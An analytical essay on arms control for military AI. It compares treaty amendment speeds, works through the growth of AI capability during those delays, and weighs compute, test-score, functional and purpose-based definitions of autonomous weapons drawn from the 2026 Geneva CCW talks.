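Russia reportedly rejected the two o'clock version because of the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. At 4:30 on the morning of 21 November, the negotiators announced a deal to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and have a group of experts report back in 2028.

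Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026) reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed that some governments had refused the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead. He expected the coming talks to work out which weapons humanitarian law allows governments to ban and which they can only regulate. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it pessimistically. The Red Cross, in ICRC (2026), regretted that the conference had not produced a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

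The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a weakly worded negotiating mandate need not prevent a treaty. In 1980 the body that drafted the convention could only define the issues for later negotiation. In 1984 governments let it negotiate, but not write the final draft. It still produced one of the strictest disarmament treaties, after relations between Washington and Moscow had improved and the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections. The consensus rule is a greater obstacle than the word "elaborate", because Russia or the United States can use that rule to block a binding text in 2028 as well.

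If the parties adopt a protocol in November 2028 and it takes effect as quickly as the laser protocol did, it will enter into force around September 2031. That would be almost 18 years after they first agreed to discuss the subject, slightly longer than the chemical convention took.

### Leaving the room

Løvold concludes that governments that are serious about binding rules must now seek them outside the CCW. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a well-known precedent. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on mines but did not agree to a ban. That October Canada invited any willing government to return and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. In December of that year 122 countries did so, and the treaty took effect in March 1999, 29 months after the invitation.

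The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons written in the same way would probably also lack the countries that build the most advanced ones. It might still influence those countries, because their allies might refuse to host or buy such weapons, and the weapons could become stigmatized. But mines are cheap, old and of limited use to a rich army. The United States set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, which suggests it expects to depend on autonomous weapons much more than it ever did on mines.

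### Changing a list without changing the treaty

The chemical convention has the most useful fast procedure for making changes among the arms treaties discussed here. Its members can change the schedules, and most other technical content in its annexes, without ratification. Once a government submits a proposal, the Executive Council has 90 days to consider it. If the council recommends approval, members have another 90 days to object. If none does, the change takes effect 180 days after the organisation announces the approval. Even if each step takes all the time allowed, the process lasts about a year.

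The change that followed the Salisbury poisoning took 27 months, including seven before any government submitted a proposal. Without Russia's objection, the new entries would have taken effect around October 2019, about eight months earlier than they did.

An objection under this procedure delays a change but may not stop it. If the conference cannot reach consensus, it can approve a technical change by a two-thirds vote, and the change then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Russia therefore had a reason to bargain in 2019 that it lacked in Geneva in 2026.

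The procedure for updating the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists cannot change the definition of a chemical weapon, which is in the main text, or the rules for inspections at short notice. Those changes require an amendment, which a majority of all members must vote for at a special conference, with no member voting against. Every member that voted in favour must then ratify it. This has mattered little because the definition already covers new poisons. If a treaty on military AI put too narrow a definition in its main text and protected it in the same way, members could update its lists but would have no practical way to cover a weapon that the definition missed.

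### Agreement between two governments

Two governments can move faster than formal timetables when they want the same thing. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged notes on the INF Treaty's coverage of exotic weapons. About two months passed between the ministers' first discussion and the confirmation that the notes were binding. Both governments wanted the Senate to approve the treaty before Reagan met Gorbachev in Moscow.

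A consultative commission's speed also depends mostly on whether both governments want an answer. The INF Treaty's commission once went 16 years without meeting. Neither that commission nor New START's could bring a new class of weapon under a limit, even if both governments were willing.

### When silence counts as consent

Unlike most treaties, shipping treaties require governments to act to block an amendment rather than to accept it. Under an earlier convention on safety at sea, agreed in 1960, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Most governments never got round to accepting, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances to enter into force.

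The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea of 1974 treats a party's silence as acceptance of amendments to its technical rules. A committee adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote and sets a deadline for objections, normally two years away and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline for every party that has not objected. An amendment therefore takes at least 18 months from adoption to enter into force.

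After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to require security plans and trained security officers on ships and in ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect on 1 July 2004, less than 19 months after adoption but almost 34 months after the attacks. Counting from the attacks, this took longer than the change to the chemical schedules. Treating silence as consent could not shorten the time needed to draft a long code.

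Tacit acceptance does not apply to the convention's articles or to its first chapter, which contains general definitions and an exemption for warships. Amendments to those parts need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties.

A military version would also lack the pressure that makes the procedure work in shipping. Foreign ports may turn away vessels from a country that objects to a safety rule, so few countries object. An army that objected to a new limit on its drones would keep flying them. Negotiators could borrow the chemical convention's rule and bind objectors as well, but that would give the countries with the most advanced weapons more reason not to join.

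### How far a capability grows in the meantime

If a capability doubles every *d* months and a legal change takes *T* months, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

before the change takes effect. The table works this out for two doubling times. Nine months is roughly how long the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter takes to double, and four months is slightly slower than the latest estimate for the length of task that AI models can finish.

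| Legal change | Months | Growth if capability doubles every 9 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the INF Treaty, April to May 1988 | 2 | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Chemical schedules, all deadlines used and no objection | 12 | 2.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Shipping rule, shortest time after adoption | 18 | 4-fold | 23-fold |
| New START, first session to entry into force | 21 | 5-fold | 38-fold |
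| Chemical schedules after Salisbury | 27 | 8-fold | 108-fold |
| Land-mine ban, invitation to entry into force | 29 | 9-fold | 150-fold |
| Ship security after 11 September 2001 | 34 | 14-fold | 360-fold |
| Laser protocol, first session to entry into force | 53 | 59-fold | 9,700-fold |

On the faster trend, the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months. If models could finish 40-hour tasks on the day of the Salisbury attack, they could have finished tasks of about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work, when the new schedules took effect 27 months later. Growth during a treaty change depends as much on the doubling time as on how long the procedure takes. Task length would grow eightfold during a 27-month change if it doubled every nine months, and by the same amount during a 12-month change if it doubled every four.

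The bottom rows are less reliable because they assume that a trend holds for years, and growth in chip sales has already slowed. The doubling times also come from civilian systems, not from weapons in service.

More basically, growth in a weapon's capability matters to a treaty definition only if it changes whether the weapon fits that definition. A Reaper with software 100 times as capable would still be an unmanned vehicle that flies on its wings and returns to base, so the old argument over the INF Treaty would be unchanged. That argument began when engineers armed an existing aircraft, not when any capability grew exponentially.

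If the boundary is a number, the parties can estimate how long it will last. A threshold set *k* times above the best system of the day lasts

d × log₂ k

months, where log₂ k is the number of doublings in a *k*-fold increase. A tenfold margin takes about 3.3 doublings to use up, so it lasts 30 months if capability doubles every nine months but only 13 if it doubles every four. Suppose that the parties start work on a revision on the day they set the threshold. With the slower doubling, even a revision as slow as the one after Salisbury would arrive in time. With the faster one, only the notes of 1988 and an unopposed change to the chemical schedules would, and the second would have about a month to spare.

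A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action has no such margin. A software update could bring a drone under the ban at any time, even if it made the software no better at recognising targets.

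## Which definitions of military AI would last

A treaty that limits military AI has to define what it limits, but manufacturers may update the software several times before the treaty takes effect. Drafters could define the systems by what went into making them, how well they perform, what they do in an attack, or what their owners intend to do with them. Different technical changes would undermine each definition.

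### Training compute

The best-known definition by input is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California put the same figure into its law on advanced AI that September.

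None of these rules is arms control, and the EU act exempts systems that serve only military purposes. A treaty could still use the same method. Before work begins, a developer knows roughly how much training compute a model will need, and a very large training run takes thousands of chips in a data centre, which outsiders have some chance of finding.

Such a threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the later version would fall outside the definition although it could do the same things. The threshold also covers a growing number of models that are no longer unusual. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model known to have passed 10²⁵ operations. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than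 30.

Those two errors call for opposite corrections. The threshold has to rise if the aim is to cover only the largest models of the day, but fall if the aim is to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. If drafters do not state their aim, their successors will have to argue about whether to raise or lower the threshold, as well as by how much.

Developers can also improve a model after training it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examined techniques such as giving a model software tools or training it briefly on examples of good work. Most of the techniques improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they typically cost less than one per cent as much as the original training. California's law counts the compute used in later training, but an extra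 one per cent will rarely push a model over the law's threshold. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem adds nothing to the compute that the law counts.

These thresholds are far too high for weapons. Training vehicle-recognition software small enough for a cheap drone might take about 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU figure. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, because a small specialised model may be dangerous in its own field. But a threshold low enough for drones would also cover the software in many cars, farm machines and security cameras.

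### Who can move the number

The European Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, or six if they extend the deadline. The Commission can also include a model below the threshold, and it can exclude one above the threshold if the company persuades it that the model does not pose the risks the law addresses. In California, a state department must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

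The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to cause human extinction unless governments stop it, tried to build similar flexibility into a treaty. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It sets a separate limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model, which partly addresses the problem Davidson and colleagues described. A technical body could adjust the limits as methods improved, without a new treaty.

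A technical body that could lower the computing ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²³ would have more power than New START's commission ever had. Lowering the ceiling would outlaw projects that had been legal the day before, and many governments would hesitate to accept this. But a fixed ceiling would become less restrictive in effect, because developers could reach higher capabilities under it each year, even though no government had agreed to that. The institute's draft would slow this by restricting research that brings superintelligence closer, which is much more intrusive than limiting computing.

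### Test scores

A treaty could instead limit models that perform above a certain level. The EU act does this in part by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It uses training compute as a shortcut for identifying models that have them. A relative definition like this never goes out of date, but a model can drop out of the category when its rivals overtake it. An arms treaty would keep limiting an old missile even if newer ones flew further, and an overtaken model is likewise as dangerous as it was at its release.

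The weakness of a fixed score is that models soon reach the top of the test. In November 2023 researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 answered 39 per cent correctly, compared with 65 per cent for experts in each field. Ten months later OpenAI's o1 did better than experts on a selected part of the test, and by the end of 2025 the best models scored above 90 per cent. A threshold at the experts' level would have covered no model at first and nearly all the leading ones two years later. Because no score can exceed 100 per cent, the parties could not have kept raising the threshold and would have had to agree on a new test.

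Combining many tests into one index, as Epoch AI does, removes the ceiling set by any single test's maximum score, but it makes the result depend on which tests the researchers include. A government whose model scored just above a treaty's limit would have good reason to dispute the choice of tests.

A developer could also keep a model's score down by testing it without the tools it would have in service, much as the INF Treaty let an owner keep a ballistic missile below the range threshold by not testing it beyond that distance. For cruise missiles, the treaty based range on fuel rather than tests. A similar rule for AI would measure what a model could do with the best tools available. The model's classification could then change whenever somebody invented a better tool, even if nobody had changed the model.

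Test scores are also a doubtful way to decide which weapons to restrict. Suppose a treaty limited drones that recognise vehicles correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. It would not restrict less accurate drones, although they are more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier.

### What the weapon does in an attack

The experts who met in Geneva under the CCW defined autonomous weapons by function. The July 2024 draft, reproduced in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) by the British advocacy group Article 36, described a weapon system that could select and engage a target by itself after activation. The December 2025 draft put back the word "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. By June 2026 the draft described "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components" that could "identify, select, and engage a target"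 without intervention by a person operating the system, as quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its final report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put several understandings on record. One, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, was that the words "is capable of" governed the whole definition. The group had not adopted proposals from some delegations to make the definition depend on the purpose for which a system was designed or on its primary function. The working definition has no legal force, but governments may use it as a starting point when they try to draft an instrument by 2028.

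This definition sets no level of speed, accuracy or computing power, so faster or smarter software does not by itself bring a weapon under it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, appears to meet the definition with technology from 1980. Sari explains that the gun searches for incoming missiles, assesses the threat, tracks them and fires without operator input. Nigeria called the definition's wording "technologically neutral", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records In den Bosch's later statement that the wording "seeks to withstand the test of time".

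A definition that includes Phalanx may be too broad. More than twenty navies use it, mostly where there are few civilians, and hardly anyone is campaigning against it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from that December, allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. The same clause allowed governments to modify the definition itself.

The word "select" caused more trouble. If an officer tells a weapon to find tanks in a certain valley, the officer has chosen the category and the weapon chooses the particular tank. Sari points out that if choosing a category counts as selecting a target, a person always takes part, so no weapon would meet the definition. The December draft prevented this by stating that a weapon still meets the definition when a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Sari would rather base the definition mainly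 on how the operator and the system divide the work.

The definition also excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets". Germany gave fire-and-forget weapons, which guide themselves after launch, as an example of what this excludes. In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A category of targets from which the weapon makes its own selection would not qualify.

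Ireland considered the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's knowledge of a target goes out of date while the weapon is in flight. A column of vehicles moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres from where the operator saw it half an hour earlier. A weapon arriving at that point has to search for the column and determine whether it has found the right one. Brazil proposed adding words about the time and circumstances of the attack. The problem gets worse with longer flight times, so endurance may be a bigger problem for the definition than intelligence.

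The delegates also argued about the word "lethal". South Korea wanted the opening sentence to refer to lethal force, while New Zealand feared that this would make the definition too narrow. Under the December draft, a system still counts if someone uses it only to damage objects or cause injury. Without such a clause, the owner of a drone for destroying radars could argue that it was not a lethal weapon. Stop Killer Robots would drop the word because it sees lethality as an effect rather than a characteristic of a weapon.

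### Weapons near the line

Because the definition depends on capability, it covers a drone that can hunt for its own targets even if its pilot always steers it by hand. That is sensible, since the pilot could switch modes in flight. A drone that would first need new software is a harder case. An army could say its drones lacked the software, as the United States said of its launchers in Romania, and outsiders could not easily check. In den Bosch's understandings do not settle whether a system is "capable" of something it could do after a five-minute update.

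Targeting software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition. Sari distinguishes it from autonomous weapons because it informs a decision to use force but does not apply force itself. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported that Israeli officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its systems were merely tools for analysts. If officers do approve targets that quickly, the definition leaves out software that has nearly as much influence over who dies as an autonomous weapon would.

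The experts could have dealt with some of this in the rules that follow the definition. A draft would have required people to review targets that AI had selected, but the United States and Russia forced the removal of that requirement, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The definition was weakened less than the duties attached to it, and governments may find it easier to agree on a definition that commits them to little.

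National definitions can change sooner. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has a definition close to the Geneva one. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026).

### Purpose and effect

A general-purpose criterion for AI weapons, modelled on the one for chemicals, might prohibit any AI system whose owner intends it to choose and attack targets without a human decision. It would exempt systems meant for permitted purposes, such as research into defences, as long as their kind and number were consistent with those purposes. It would cover future software of any design, and it could cover a program that only recommends targets if the owner meant officers to approve its choices automatically.

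None of the Geneva drafts went that far, but the December 2025 text used part of the same structure. States were to refrain from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. They could keep such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in the minimum quantity necessary. This closely resembles the chemical convention's test of type, quantity and purpose. The delegations that wanted the definition to depend on a system's design purpose were proposing something different, because their wording would have narrowed it. Ireland opposed a reference to design because it would create another loophole. A manufacturer could say it had designed a drone for reconnaissance and that its ability to attack was incidental.

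Other proposals concern what a weapon may attack. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) suggests regulating a weapon's target profile, meaning the conditions under which it applies force, such as detecting a heat pattern that matches a tank's engine. Every weapon that finds its own targets needs such a profile, whatever sensors or software it uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) applies this idea. It would ban autonomous weapons that have target profiles representing people or are triggered by a person's presence. It would allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

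The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that has carried soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target during the journey, but it becomes a civilian object again when the army returns it, and a weapon relying on an old description would not detect the change. A tank remains a military object wherever it is. Better sensors would not alter this distinction, but new tactics might. If soldiers began to fight from motorcycles, for example, a target profile for motorcycles would in practice be a profile for the people riding them, and a drafter would have to decide whether it "represents" a person.

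The July 2026 draft would also forbid using an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. This rule would apply to any future technology. However, the commander who wants to use the weapon usually judges whether its effects are predictable, and other governments learn only after the attack whether that judgment was sound.

The strongest objection to a criterion based on purpose is that general-purpose software has no fixed purpose. The same language model can translate captured letters or rank targets, depending on what an officer types. Counting copies would not show what they are used for, so the remaining evidence would be orders, contracts and records of use, which armies keep secret for many reasons besides hiding violations.

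### One drone, one program and two upgrades

Suppose that in late 2026 an army has a small attack drone and a program that helps officers find targets. The drone's pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, and the drone's software follows it even if jamming cuts the link. Training that software took 10²⁰ operations, and it recognises 85 per cent of the vehicles in a standard set of test images. The officers' program searches video and intercepted messages and produces a ranked list of possible targets. It runs on a language model with 31 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments of text. Training the model took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scores 142 on a general index of capability.

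The manufacturer now offers an upgrade called Area Search. It lets the drone patrol a square ten kilometres across and attack any vehicle that matches a stored profile. The program can also send the first entries on its list directly to drones in the air. Training for the upgrade takes another 10¹⁸ operations, and the drone's accuracy and the program's score stay the same.

A rival company offers Big Model, which does not change the drone but replaces the program's language model with one that took ten times as much compute and scores 165 on the index. The lists improve, but officers still approve each target and pilots still carry out each attack. The table shows the results of applying the four definitions, with an input threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The capability thresholds are 90 per cent on the image test for the drone and 150 on the index for the program.

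| Definition | Covered before any upgrade | Covered after Area Search | Covered after Big Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Neither | Neither | The program |
| Test score | Neither | Neither | The program |
| Function (Geneva wording) | Neither | The drone, and the program when linked to it | Neither |
| Purpose (choosing and attacking targets without a human decision) | Neither, if officers really decide | Both, if the army intends to use the new mode | Neither, if officers really decide |

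The thresholds for compute and test scores cover Big Model, which leaves people in charge of every attack, but not Area Search, which takes people out of that role. They are therefore wrong for a treaty meant to keep people in control of attacks. They might be right for a treaty about models that could plan a whole campaign or design new weapons, because such a model would be dangerous even if it only gave advice. The institute's proposed compute ceiling of 10²⁴ would also have ruled out the program's original language model, before either upgrade.

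The functional definition gives the answer the Geneva experts wanted, but a manufacturer could avoid it with a small change to the controls. Suppose Area Search showed each target to an officer, and the drone could attack only if the officer pressed a button within five seconds. The system would arguably fall outside the definition because a person would intervene every time, although five seconds is too short to check much. If the drone would instead attack unless the officer stopped it within five seconds, it could still attack without intervention, so the definition would still cover it. Whether the definition covers a system therefore depends much more on the design of the officer's screen than on the quality of the software.

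Area Search could also lead to a legal review, carried out by the army that wanted the upgrade. The December draft called for a review when a state develops or acquires an autonomous weapon. It also said governments should review changes to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affect how it identifies, selects and engages targets, but that clause would not strictly apply because this drone was not an autonomous weapon before the upgrade.

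If a treaty defined military AI by its purpose, the army might claim that it bought the Area Search software only to practise defending its own vehicles. The claim would be believable if the file were on six drones at a training range. But an inspector who counted six drones with the file in the morning could not rule out that it would be copied to six thousand by the evening.

### Rules of conduct

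Some governments and researchers, including Vaynman and Volpe, hope to avoid these problems by agreeing on how armies should behave. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons have received growing attention since 2023, including at a series of summits on responsible military AI. More than 60 countries signed a document at the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its successor, which was meant to put the earlier ideas into practice. Avoiding hard definitions has evidently not been enough to keep governments' support.

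Rules of conduct must also define what they apply to. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which required pilots to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's aircraft and ships. The agreement did not limit either side's forces, but it still defined an aircraft as a "manned" military craft and a warship partly by its crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Americans had to bring the drone down in the water. Under the 1972 definition, the Reaper was not an aircraft, so the agreement did not require the pilot to take special caution around it. New START also used the word "manned", which left pilotless bombers outside its limits.

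In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Few people would dispute that a program that launches nuclear missiles by itself contradicts that statement. It is less clear whether the decision includes the work of a program that reports an incoming attack to a president and recommends a response within minutes.

Confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons, can work with looser definitions because mistakes do less harm. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such an agreement might require navies to signal when a vessel is operating without a crew or a remote pilot. If the definition were too broad, some ordinary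 ships would send an unnecessary signal. Under a treaty that capped autonomous vessels, the same mistake would count those ships against a navy's quota, giving its government a strong reason to dispute the wording.
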